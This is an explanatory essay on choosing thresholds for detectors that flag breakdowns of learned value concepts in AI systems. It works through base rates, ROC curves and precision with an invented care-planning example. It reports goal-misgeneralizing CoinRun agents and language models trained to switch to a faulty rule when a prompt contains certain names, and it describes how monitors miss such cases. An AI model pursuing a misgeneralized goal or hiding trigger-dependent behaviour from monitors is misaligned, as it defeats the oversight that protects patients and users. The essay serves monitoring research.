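# Setting detection thresholds when misses are catastrophic and breakdowns are rare

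## What a breakdown detector does and how it can err

A breakdown detector is software that checks an AI system's decisions for situations in which a value the system has learned, such as consent or harm, no longer settles what to do. Systems learn such values from examples because nobody can write a full definition of consent in advance. The learned version works as long as new situations resemble the examples in the ways that matter. When a situation doesn't, the system can keep operating as competently as usual while applying a value that no longer fits.

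A *breakdown* is a situation in which the learned concept yields a verdict its makers would not endorse, or no determinate verdict. An *ordinary case* is a situation in which the concept still applies. The detector assigns every situation a *score*, with higher scores indicating more evidence of a breakdown. When the score exceeds a fixed *threshold*, the detector raises a *flag*, which triggers a *review* by a person or a second system. Choosing the threshold is hard when real breakdowns are very rare and a single missed one could be a catastrophe.

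### How a learned concept stops applying

In *Generalised models*, a series of posts on moving from one imperfect model of the world to another, Stuart Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when concepts that work in the old model break down in the new one. One of his examples is a factory that sorts two kinds of object. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that stay dark at night. Bleggs are blue, furred eggs that glow. A system trained to count rubes may have learned to count red things, smooth things, cubes, or any weighted mixture of these, and every version gives the same total on the training objects. If a red cube with fur then turns up, a system that counts red things includes it and a system that counts smooth things leaves it out. The training data gives no reason to prefer either answer.

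A concept splinters only when features that went together in training separate and the classification depends on which of them the system uses. Novelty alone is not enough. If some rubes turn out to be reddish purple and some bleggs bluish purple, all the versions still classify them the same way, and the concept survives. Armstrong treats splintering as a matter of degree, so a score suits it better than a yes or no.

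He also distinguishes two kinds of breakdown that can look the same from outside. Sometimes people have a definite preference but have never spelled it out, so more feedback will settle the matter. Sometimes the preference is still undefined at that point, so asking people produces no answer.

The factory is a thought experiment, but much the same thing happened to a trained agent in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a great variety of levels in which the coin always sat at the far right, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored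 the coin. (They did not ignore it completely: they missed it somewhat less often than an agent would for which the coin was invisible.)

Throughout training, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had been the same event, so the reward, though correct, gave the agent no way to distinguish them. The agent could also have learned to go to the end wall, so Langosco and colleagues built levels where it could walk through that wall. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic and the part that chose the agent's actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

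An obvious remedy is to include the awkward situations in training. This worked well in CoinRun, where agents went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. But the remedy requires enough of these situations to train on. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games and varied the share of training levels that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one, from 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10. Under standard training, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until such levels made up about 10% of the total in two of the games and about 1% in the third.

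Suppose each level's reward ranges from 0 to 1, and levels that reveal whether the agent has the wrong goal make up a share α of training. Failing all of these levels lowers the agent's average reward by at most α. If training stops once the average is within a small margin ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, an agent can finish training with the wrong goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results with methods that seek out the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable result. The strongest version worked at every nonzero share of telling levels they tried. But it required knowing the best achievable result for each maze exactly, which current methods usually can't supply, and weaker versions still failed when telling levels were rare enough. The approach also assumes that the reward is trustworthy in odd situations, which is a lot to assume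 for a value like consent, because those are the situations where people do not know what to reward. The paper also cites other researchers' work on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do, with a penalty for asking, and a breakdown detector belongs to the same family of methods.

### A care-planning assistant

Consider an invented case, with invented figures. A care-planning assistant makes 1,000,000 decisions a year under a learned concept of consent, and 10 of those decisions are real breakdowns. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are real breakdowns, is therefore 1 in 100,000. (By coincidence, that is also the smallest nonzero share of telling levels in the maze experiments.)

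In the assistant's training records, the signs of consent nearly always occurred together. The patient understood the proposal, said yes, was under no pressure, and wanted the same thing the week before and the week after. Now the assistant must establish whether a patient with a brain implant consents to keeping it on. With the implant running, he is lucid and says yes without hesitation. With it off, he wants it gone. The implant changes the very wishes the assistant is asking about. A concept of consent based on the spoken yes may therefore give a different answer from one based on the patient's settled wishes, and the training records contain no cases that distinguish the two.

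Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, discusses a 62-year-old Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease who received deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes stimulate particular regions of the brain. He developed a manic state that medication could not control, and while the device was on he did not count as able to give informed consent. Philosophers have disagreed about what was at stake. Kraemer treats the case as a question of authenticity and suggests that the patient might have chosen to keep the device on because he felt more himself that way. Glannon treats it as a question of autonomy, because the patient autonomously agreed to a treatment that then took away his capacity to decide about it. Richter objects that Kraemer's reading is speculative without the patient's own testimony. He doubts that the underlying puzzle has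 a solution, though he thinks an instruction written before the operation might help to some extent. If specialists with the full case record cannot agree, it would be odd to expect a concept learned from routine cases to give a definite answer.

How often breakdowns happen depends a great deal on who the patients are. According to *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, an estimated 4% of patients who receive stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, a common target in Parkinson's disease, develop *hypomania*. This is a persistently elevated mood with abnormal energy. Patients with hypomania can still have the capacity to consent, so the 4% is not an estimate of breakdowns. Still, an assistant that worked only in a brain-stimulation clinic would face a far higher base rate of breakdowns than one that plans care for everyone, and the figure of 10 in a million is for the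 more general assistant.

### Scores, errors and overlap

When a detector checks a decision, there are four possible outcomes. If the decision is a breakdown, flagging it is a hit and letting it through is a miss. If the decision is an ordinary case, flagging it is a false alarm, which wastes someone's time, and letting it through is correct.

Three rates describe how well the detector does, and people mix them up constantly because each is a share of something different:

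- The *miss rate* is the share of real breakdowns that the detector fails to flag. In the running case it is a share of 10. The *hit rate* is one minus the miss rate.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of ordinary cases that the detector flags, a share of 999,990.
- *Precision* is the share of flags that are real breakdowns. It depends on the base rate as well as on the detector, and when breakdowns are this rare, most flags are false even if the false-alarm rate looks tiny.

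A detector makes errors when the same reading can come from either of the conditions it is meant to tell apart. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with a test for glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. In the example, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes give readings from 10 to 50. A reading of 45 therefore indicates disease, but a reading of 25 could come from either kind of eye, and no cutoff will sort all such patients correctly. Better evidence could shrink the overlap, but moving the cutoff only changes which patients the test gets wrong.

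The same model applies to the care-planning assistant. Suppose the scores of ordinary cases form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of breakdowns form a bell curve of the same width with an average of 3. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called the *separation* and written d' (pronounced "d-prime"), so here d' = 3.

This picture comes from signal detection theory, which began with radar experts in the Second World War, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*, and with mathematical work on ideal detectors at the University of Michigan in the 1950s. Spike Tanner, Swets and David Green then brought the theory into psychology, according to Acoustics Today (2021), and it later became a standard tool in medical diagnosis.

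Assuming two equal bell curves is a simplification. Swets and colleagues report that real detectors depart from this idealised shape, though usually not by much. That is only partly reassuring here, because a threshold meant to catch nearly every breakdown depends on the far lower tail of the breakdown curve, and 10 breakdowns a year provide very little data about that tail.

### Moving the threshold

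Once the two curves are fixed, only the threshold is left to choose. A *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*, whose name comes from electronics, shows every possible choice. It plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis.

For d' = 3, the curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the detector flags almost nothing. As the threshold falls, the curve climbs almost straight up, reaching a hit rate of 50% at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, and 84% at a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. It then bends, passes 93% at a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, and flattens out towards the top right corner, where the detector flags everything.

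The slope at any point equals the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a score exactly at that point's threshold is during a breakdown than in an ordinary case. At a threshold of 3, the ratio is about 90. At 1.5, halfway between the two averages, it is 1, so a score there is not evidence either way.

The area under the curve summarizes the detector's performance without reference to any threshold. A useless detector traces the diagonal and has an area of 0.5, while a perfect one has an area of 1. With d' = 3 the area is about 0.983. Swets and colleagues interpret the area as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. At d' = 3, then, an ordinary case outscores a breakdown about 1.7% of the time. With 999,990 ordinary cases a year, about 17,000 of them on average score higher than any given breakdown.

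A more lenient threshold raises both hits and false alarms. Swets and colleagues illustrate this tradeoff with breast cancer screening, where loosening the threshold might find 95 of every 100 cancers instead of 80, but also falsely warn 50 of every 100 healthy women instead of 20. The tradeoff is much steeper in the running case. The thresholds below are in standard deviations above the ordinary average, and the yearly figures are expected averages.

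| Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Breakdowns missed a year | Flags a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.13% | 5 | about 1,400 |
| 2 | 16% | 2.3% | 1.6 | about 22,800 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 16% | 0.23 | about 159,000 |
| 0 | 0.13% | 50% | 0.013 | about 500,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 catches between three and four more breakdowns a year, with roughly 6,300 extra flags for each. Lowering it from 2 to 1 adds about 100,000 flags per additional breakdown caught. Lowering it from 1 to 0 adds about 1.6 million per additional breakdown, more than the number of decisions the assistant makes in a year, because this step catches only about one more breakdown every five years. The miss rate is still above zero at that point, and under bell curves it reaches zero only when the detector flags everything.

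A better score would ease the trade-off between misses and false alarms, because a larger separation raises the whole curve, while a new threshold only moves the detector along it. If d' were 4, holding the miss rate at 2.3% would produce about 23,000 flags a year instead of 159,000. Reviewers would still have to check those 23,000 flags to find about 10 breakdowns.

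## What the score can and cannot reveal

The example with two bell curves three standard deviations apart relied on a score that rises when the concept of consent breaks down. Nobody can measure such a breakdown directly. Existing scores measure signs that tend to accompany one: uncertainty in the system, an unusual input, unusual internal activity, or disagreement between several concepts that all fit the training data. How well a detector separates breakdowns from ordinary cases depends on how closely these signs track breakdowns. A detector can miss a breakdown that shows no sign or flag an ordinary case that does.

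A patient might answer the care-planning assistant through an eye-tracking keyboard, in a language that hardly appears in the training records. Her input is very strange, but the concept of consent applies as well as ever if she understands the plan, wants it and is under no pressure. The concept does break down for the man with the brain implant, but if his record mentions the implant only as one line in a list of past operations, he looks like hundreds of thousands of other lucid patients who said yes.

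### Uncertainty and distance

The easiest score to compute is the system's own uncertainty. A classifier gives each possible label a probability, so the score can be one minus the highest probability, or the *entropy*, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across the labels. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that these scores measure how hard it is to choose among the labels the model was trained on, while a detector of unfamiliar cases must measure whether the case belongs under any of those labels.

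Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, show objects from several classes. Models are rightly unsure which label to give them, even though the photographs come from the same collection as the training data. When Li and colleagues tried to separate such photographs from images of things outside the known classes, the area under the ROC curve was only around 0.6, not far above chance.

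The opposite error is more dangerous here. With thresholds that let 95% of ordinary images pass, uncertainty scores also let through more than 60% of the unfamiliar images, on average across 14 models. In a language task, more than 90% of the examples from two unfamiliar collections passed as ordinary. (One of those collections, SNLI, poses the same task with the same three possible answers, so a breakdown detector may be right to let its examples through.)

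A second family of scores measures distance from the training data. The distance can be measured on the raw input or on *features*, the internal numbers a network computes from it. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the average, adjusting for how widely the data spread in each direction.

Distance in feature space is useful only if the features capture the relevant difference. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. Its training had never required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped so heavily that the Mahalanobis score reached an area of only 0.537. Even when the features capture the relevant difference, the distance also reflects many irrelevant differences. Keeping only the most useful features raised the area by more than 10 percentage points on average,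 but choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best choice for one kind of image made the detector worse at others.

A full probability model of ordinary data has a similar gap, because it supplies only one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio that the detector needs. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, ordinary readings follow a bell curve around 0 and anomalous readings follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary readings treats 2 and −2 as equally improbable. Yet a reading of 2 is about 7 times more probable in an anomalous case, while a reading of −2 is about 400 times more probable in an ordinary one.

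Training the detector on examples of breakdowns would help only if the examples resembled the cases that turn up later, and nobody knows what future breakdowns of consent will be. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards, porcupines and a third class, "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third class. The network recognized bottles and cans as "anything else" but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

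Li and colleagues also test only whether a score can detect novelty. They point out that a good system should cope with many new inputs, such as images from a different hospital, without flagging them. Even a perfect novelty detector would therefore flag the woman with the eye-tracking keyboard and could miss the man with the implant.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that other approaches may be necessary if no level that reveals the wrong goal is available before deployment. They point to *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which returned to CoinRun for an experiment on asking for help.

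Trinh and colleagues trained one agent on levels with the coin at the far right and then moved the coin. A second agent, which had trained on the moved coins, stood in for a human supervisor and chose the next action whenever the first agent's score crossed a threshold. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 seeds, the numbers from which the game generates its levels, and compared methods that used the second agent equally often.

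The five uncertainty measures were the probability of the agent's most likely action, the probability of the action it chose, the raw network output behind each of these, and the entropy over all actions. Using any of the five to decide when to ask for help worked better than never asking, with no significant difference between them. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already run past the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was the only thing that had changed.

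Trinh and colleagues set each threshold at a percentile of the scores from the training levels. With a threshold at the 20th percentile, for example, the agent made requests at very nearly 20% of the steps in the new levels too. So moving the coin must have left the overall distribution of the agent's uncertainty almost unchanged.

They next tried Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map ordinary observations close to a central point and uses the distance from that point as the score. It barely improved on the uncertainty measures when applied to raw images. It did clearly better on the agent's own features, but its requests showed no correlation with the appearance of the coin. An agent that asked at random, with a fixed probability at every step, significantly outperformed all five uncertainty measures and roughly tied with Deep SVDD.

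Trinh and colleagues suspect that asking at random worked because it spread the requests over the whole level, so the supervisor often took over before the agent had gone wrong. This advantage would not carry over to the care-planning assistant, because a consent decision may offer only one chance to ask, while a level of CoinRun offers many. If the detector flagged 10% of decisions at random, it would miss 90% of the breakdowns.

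To find out how much better a detector could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies for requesting help on the levels with moved coins, although in practice nobody would have that data in advance. Both far outperformed everything else. The policy that saw the raw images asked for help at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that saw only the agent's features asked at 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, because it had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

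They suggest that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. During training, the coin gave the agent no information beyond what it got from the end wall, so there was no pressure to track it. This evidence is indirect, because asking near ledges worked well enough that the policy might have ignored the coin even if the features represented it. Still, the explanation fits the earlier finding that the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. If it is right, an assistant whose training records never separated a spoken yes from a settled wish may not represent the difference, in which case no score computed from its features could detect it.

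Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 23 methods, 19 game and robot environments and more than 2,600 trained policies. No method came first in more than 3 environments, and asking at random with a tuned probability beat more elaborate methods in several. Uncertainty scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, so the ranking in CoinRun does not generalize. When Danesh and colleagues trained policies on the new conditions, those whose inputs included the raw observations did better than those given only the agent's internal information in 15 of the 19 environments.

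They also had to choose thresholds without seeing the new conditions. To do this, they trained a weakened agent on only a few tasks, let the fully trained agent act as its expert, and picked the threshold that worked best for this pair on familiar tasks. Choosing the threshold with full knowledge of the new conditions brought little improvement in most environments. Replacing the scores with a policy that had learned from the new conditions when to ask brought a large improvement in 10 of the 19, so in these experiments a better threshold could not make up for a poor score.

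### Unusual activity inside the system

A language model's *activations* are the numbers its layers compute while it processes a text. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for unusual patterns in these numbers, without assuming anything about what causes a failure. Researchers hope it can flag cases where a model reaches a normal-looking answer through an abnormal internal process.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. In the harder version, the detectors' only examples of normal behavior were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The detectors then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among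 hard questions with twelve new names of each type.

The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic, with areas at or close to 1. Results varied widely on the other subjects. The average area across detectors for questions about city populations was 0.91 on Mistral but 0.49 on Llama, which is no better than chance. For judging the sentiment of a text, the average was 0.49 on Mistral and 0.53 on Llama.

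Some of these failures were not the detectors' fault. On three subjects Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently in the test questions, so there was no quirk to find. But it had learned the quirk for populations and sentiment, and detection was poor there too. (The population questions had a flaw: the correct answers to the easy and hard questions differed almost completely, which may have confused the detectors. The sentiment questions had no such extreme imbalance.)

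Detection worked about as well on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer as on those where it gave the wrong one. The Mahalanobis score on Mistral's activations, for instance, reached an area of 0.83 on the first group and 0.79 on the second. The detector was therefore responding to a change of method, whether or not the answer was wrong. If the care-planning assistant reached the right verdict on consent by an unusual method, a flag would be a false alarm.

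The detectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The performance of two different scores computed from activations had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers of the network. Running five such detectors would therefore provide much less protection than running five independent ones. A score based on how strongly parts of the network influenced the answer was less closely correlated, at 0.60, but simply combining it with the activations did not improve detection. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the approach may be useful when stakes are low, and that high-stakes use probably requires advances in both detection and evaluation.

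### Disagreement between concepts

Armstrong's red cube with fur suggests a more direct score than one that measures how strange the cube is. A detector can keep several concepts that all fit the training data, such as "red things" and "smooth things", and check whether they classify the cube differently. This score comes closest to the definition of splintering. It ignores novelty that doesn't change the classification, so the detector does not flag the woman with the eye-tracking keyboard as long as every version of consent classifies her case the same way.

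*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the underlying problem *goal-environment ambiguity*. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning a set of concepts instead of one when the training data cannot resolve this ambiguity.

Training several copies of a model is not enough, because they may all settle on the same shortcut. Li and colleagues also note that more ordinary data reduces uncertainty about which model is right, which makes disagreement between the copies less useful for revealing unfamiliar cases. The method in *Agree to Disagree* therefore forces the models to agree on the training data and disagree on other data. *Diversify and Disambiguate*, by Lee and colleagues, similarly learns a diverse set of hypotheses, then chooses between them using a little extra information, such as a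 few labels.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), from the company Aligned AI, applied the idea to the moved coin. Its algorithm produced two candidate goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person could pick the right one by looking at an example image for each, which takes one bit of information. A standard agent got the coin in 59% of the new levels, barely more than the 56% for a crude policy of always moving right. After the human choice, the new agent got it in 72%. A cautious version that pursued both goals without asking anyone got it in 65%. The algorithm is proprietary and these are the company's own results, but they show that the right alternative can be found without any reward in the new levels.

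However, the agent explored 50 levels with moved coins before the algorithm proposed its two goals. These levels were unlabeled but contained the situation that separates the goals. A random sample of 50 decisions by the care-planning assistant would almost certainly contain no breakdown. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* also reports that such methods are highly sensitive to the distribution of the data.

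Agreement between models guarantees little about their accuracy. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) points out that two models that each err on a share ε of cases can disagree on anywhere from no cases, if they make the same errors, to a share 2ε, if they never err on the same case. The paper found that disagreement closely tracked the error rate in practice, but that result is an average over many cases and does not rule out a rare case in which every model is wrong in the same way.

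The detector's designer must also choose which concepts to include. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of records, and some are absurd, such as "a patient consents unless her file number is higher than any seen so far". If the detector kept them all, at least two would disagree about any new case, so it would flag everything. If it kept only a few sensible ones, it would miss any breakdown that depends on a distinction nobody thought of. For the man with the implant, a detector that compares "said yes" with "has wanted this for weeks" would work only if his record included his wishes with the implant off.

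### Breakdowns that look ordinary

Every one of these scores can leave some breakdowns with exactly the same distribution of scores as ordinary cases. Call their share of all breakdowns *u*. The detector flags these hidden breakdowns only as often as it flags ordinary cases, so it misses them at a rate of one minus the false-alarm rate. The overall miss rate is then

(1 − u) × (miss rate for detectable breakdowns) + u × (1 − false-alarm rate).

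With the bell curves at d' = 3, a threshold of about 0.67 gives a miss rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. If 5% of breakdowns are hidden, and so are missed 75% of the time, the real miss rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 75%, or 4.7%. On average, the assistant would miss a breakdown about every two years instead of every ten, and reviewers would still have to check 250,000 flags a year.

The error grows as the threshold gets more cautious:

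| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Nominal miss rate | Miss rate if 5% are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 6.4% |
| 0.67 | 25% | 1% | 4.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.13% | 2.6% |

At a threshold of 3, the hidden breakdowns add little to the miss rate, because the detector already misses half of all breakdowns. At a threshold of 0, they make the real miss rate about twenty times the nominal one. Even if the score caught every detectable breakdown, getting the overall miss rate down to 1% would require flagging 80% of ordinary cases, about 800,000 decisions a year.

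Nobody knows how large u is for consent, and a test set won't necessarily reveal it, because people assemble test sets from breakdowns that somebody noticed. Image recognition gives a rough idea of its size. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier with examples of both ordinary and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with features from the largest model they tested, which had trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's area under the ROC curve was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. If indistinguishable images accounted for the whole shortfall, they would make up more than a tenth of the unfamiliar images, since an indistinguishable image still outscores an ordinary one half the time. But partial overlap could explain some of the gap, so the true share may be much smaller.

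Whether a breakdown is hidden also depends on what information the detector uses. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors against nine artificial faults in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. One fault replaced each sensor reading with a reading from a few steps earlier. Each delayed reading is ordinary on its own, so a detector that examines readings one at a time can't detect the fault. A detector that also predicted the next reading from the last one and the action taken could partly detect it, but reached an area of only 0.697. A detector for consent could similarly gain from using a patient's earlier wishes alongside today's answer. The added information would reduce u, which changing the threshold would not do.

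### Why a good benchmark result can mislead

Researchers usually report the area under the ROC curve, often with the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. Mittag and colleagues recorded both, along with the delay before the detector raised an alarm at its own preset threshold. The table gives the results for the detector with the largest area on each of six faults. The longest possible delay was 334 steps, and a detector that never raised an alarm also scored 334.

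| Fault | Area under the curve | False alarms at 95% detection | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Altered dynamics | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Stuck engine control | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Gradual drift | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Delayed readings | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Altered dynamics for one action only | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

Altered dynamics and a stuck engine control gave almost the same area under the curve, but the stuck control produced three times as many false alarms at 95% detection. The detector for altered dynamics was far slower to raise an alarm because its preset threshold was the highest score it had given to any ordinary case set aside for calibration. These results show that a detector can rank cases well and still be of little use at its operating threshold. They come from sensor and control faults in a single game, so they don't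 measure how often value concepts fail.

A high area can even come from something unrelated to the fault. Mittag and colleagues took flights with no fault and labelled the later part of each as anomalous. One detector reached an area of 0.812 because its score drifted upward during a flight. When they compared faulty flights with normal ones at the same moment in the flight, its average area fell from 0.901 to 0.539.

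The area is a poor guide because it averages over every possible false-alarm rate. If the reviewers can check 1% of the assistant's decisions, only the leftmost 1% of the ROC curve matters, and it contributes at most 0.01 to the total area. The upper end of the curve, where the detector misses almost nothing, has just as little influence. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) studies filters that screen language-model inputs for attacks and reports a gap between how well they rank cases and how useful they are under realistic limits on false alarms.

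The false-alarm rate at 95% detection at least refers to a definite threshold, but that threshold misses one breakdown in 20, which for the care-planning assistant is one every two years. The figure also doesn't measure how many false alarms a stricter standard would cause. Two invented detectors show why this matters. Detector A's scores follow the familiar bell curves, with d' = 3. Detector B scores 97% of breakdowns above every ordinary case, but the other 3% are indistinguishable from ordinary cases. B has a slightly larger area under the ROC curve, 0.985 against 0.983, and at 95% detection it raises no false alarms, while A flags 8.8% of ordinary cases. Anyone choosing by these two figures would pick B. At 99% detection, however, A flags 25% of ordinary cases and B flags 67%.

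(The usual abbreviation for the second figure, FPR95, needs care as well. Mittag and colleagues use it for the share of ordinary cases flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. Li and colleagues use it for the share of anomalies missed when 95% of ordinary cases pass.)

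## Why most flags are false when breakdowns are rare

Researchers measure hit rates and false-alarm rates on cases they have already sorted into breakdowns and non-breakdowns. A reviewer has only a flag, so she needs to know the precision, the chance that a flagged case is a breakdown. For the care-planning assistant, with d' = 3, precision is below half a percent at every threshold that catches at least half of the breakdowns.

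### From counts to odds

With the threshold at 3, the detector flags 5 of the year's 10 breakdowns and 1,350 ordinary decisions (0.135% of them). The precision is therefore 5/1,355, or about 0.37%.

The same count works for any detector. Call the base rate p, the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f. Out of N decisions, the detector raises N × p × h real flags and N × (1 − p) × f false ones. N cancels, which leaves

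precision = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

This is Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of a flag given a breakdown into the probability of a breakdown given a flag.

Odds make the arithmetic easier to follow. Dividing the real flags by the false ones gives

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (h / f)

*The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) recommends this form as a simpler way to work out how much a medical study should change someone's mind. Before any flag, the odds that one of the assistant's decisions is a breakdown are 10 to 999,990, or 1 to 99,999. At a threshold of 3, h / f is 0.5 / 0.00135, or about 370, so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 270.

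(The 370 is the likelihood ratio of a flag as such. A score of exactly 3 has a ratio of only 90. The figure for flags as a whole is higher because they include all the scores above 3, which are stronger evidence.)

| Threshold | Miss rate | Real flags a year | False flags a year | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Real flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 50% | 5 | 1,350 | 370 | 1 in about 270 |
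| 1.355 | 5% | 9.5 | 87,700 | 11 | 1 in about 9,200 |
| 0.674 | 1% | 9.9 | 250,000 | 4 | 1 in about 25,000 |
| −0.09 | 0.1% | 9.99 | 536,000 | 1.9 | 1 in about 54,000 |

The last threshold, with a miss rate of 0.1%, is slightly below the average score of ordinary cases, so the detector flags more than half of all decisions. Flagging decisions at random would give a likelihood ratio of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, 1 in 100,000. At this threshold, both are less than twice as high.

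### An old result in psychology

Psychologists ran into this problem when they tried to diagnose rare conditions with questionnaires. *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (Rosen, 1954) used suicide to show the limits of predicting any infrequent event. *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) is the standard statement of the problem. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen had noticed that colleagues tended to treat a sign's hit rate as its precision. Someone who makes this mistake with the care-planning assistant would take a 99% hit rate to mean that 99% of flags are real, when only 0.004% are.

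The chance that a positive result is correct depends heavily on the base rate. Vrieze (2016), in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, illustrates this with a test that has a hit rate of 87.5% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A patient who tests positive has an 8% chance of having the disease at a clinic where 1% of patients have it, and a 74% chance at a clinic where 25% do. Meehl and Rosen complained that base rates were "virtually never reported", which made it hard to judge whether most published tests were useful.

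Their own standard was that a test should produce more correct decisions than always giving the more common answer. Vrieze gives an example from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. When 45% of a group has the condition, one of its scales classifies 82% of the group correctly, compared with 55% for always answering "no". When only 16% has it, the scale classifies 74% correctly, compared with 84% for always answering "no".

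A care-planning detector does badly when judged by overall accuracy. A rule of never flagging anything is right in about 99.999% of decisions and makes 10 errors a year, while the detector with its threshold at 3 makes 1,355. The detector can beat the rule only if it raises more true flags than false ones, and with d' = 3 the best it can do is about 9.95 errors a year, at a threshold of 5.34. But overall accuracy treats a missed breakdown as no worse than an unnecessary review, which almost nobody believes about consent. Claims about a detector's overall accuracy can therefore be ignored, and doing worse than the rule is a poor reason to switch the detector off.

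### How low the false-alarm rate must be

When breakdowns are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate can improve precision far more than raising the hit rate, because a hit rate of 50% can at most double while a false-alarm rate can fall by many orders of magnitude. If the detector at threshold 3 caught all 10 breakdowns instead of 5, with no extra false alarms, precision would double from 1 real flag in 271 to 1 in 136. If it still caught only 5 but its false-alarm rate fell by a factor of 100, there would be 13 or 14 false flags a year, and 27% of all flags would be real.

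For half the flags to be real, false flags must be as rare as real ones. At a 1% miss rate, there are 9.9 real flags a year, which allows 9.9 false flags among 999,990 ordinary decisions, or about 1 in 100,000. The threshold would have to sit about 4.27 standard deviations above the ordinary average to keep false flags that rare, and 2.33 below the breakdown average to keep misses at 1%, which requires a separation of about 6.6 standard deviations between the two averages.

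That is very far from 3. With the miss rate held at 1%, 1 flag in about 4,800 would be real at a separation (d') of 4, 1 in 380 at 5, and 1 in 13 at 6. The best result in the lunar-lander benchmark was an area under the ROC curve of 0.999, which corresponds to a d' of about 4.4 if the scores follow two bell curves of equal width. At a d' of 6.6, the area would be within two parts in a million of 1.

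Raising the existing detector's threshold to about 5.1 would also make half of its flags real, but the detector would then miss 98% of the breakdowns.

### Axelsson's intrusion detector

Computer security has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) analyzed it for a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. He assumed that the installation produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two attempted intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in 10 records. The base rate is therefore 20 intrusive records in a million, or 1 in 50,000, which is twice the care-planning assistant's.

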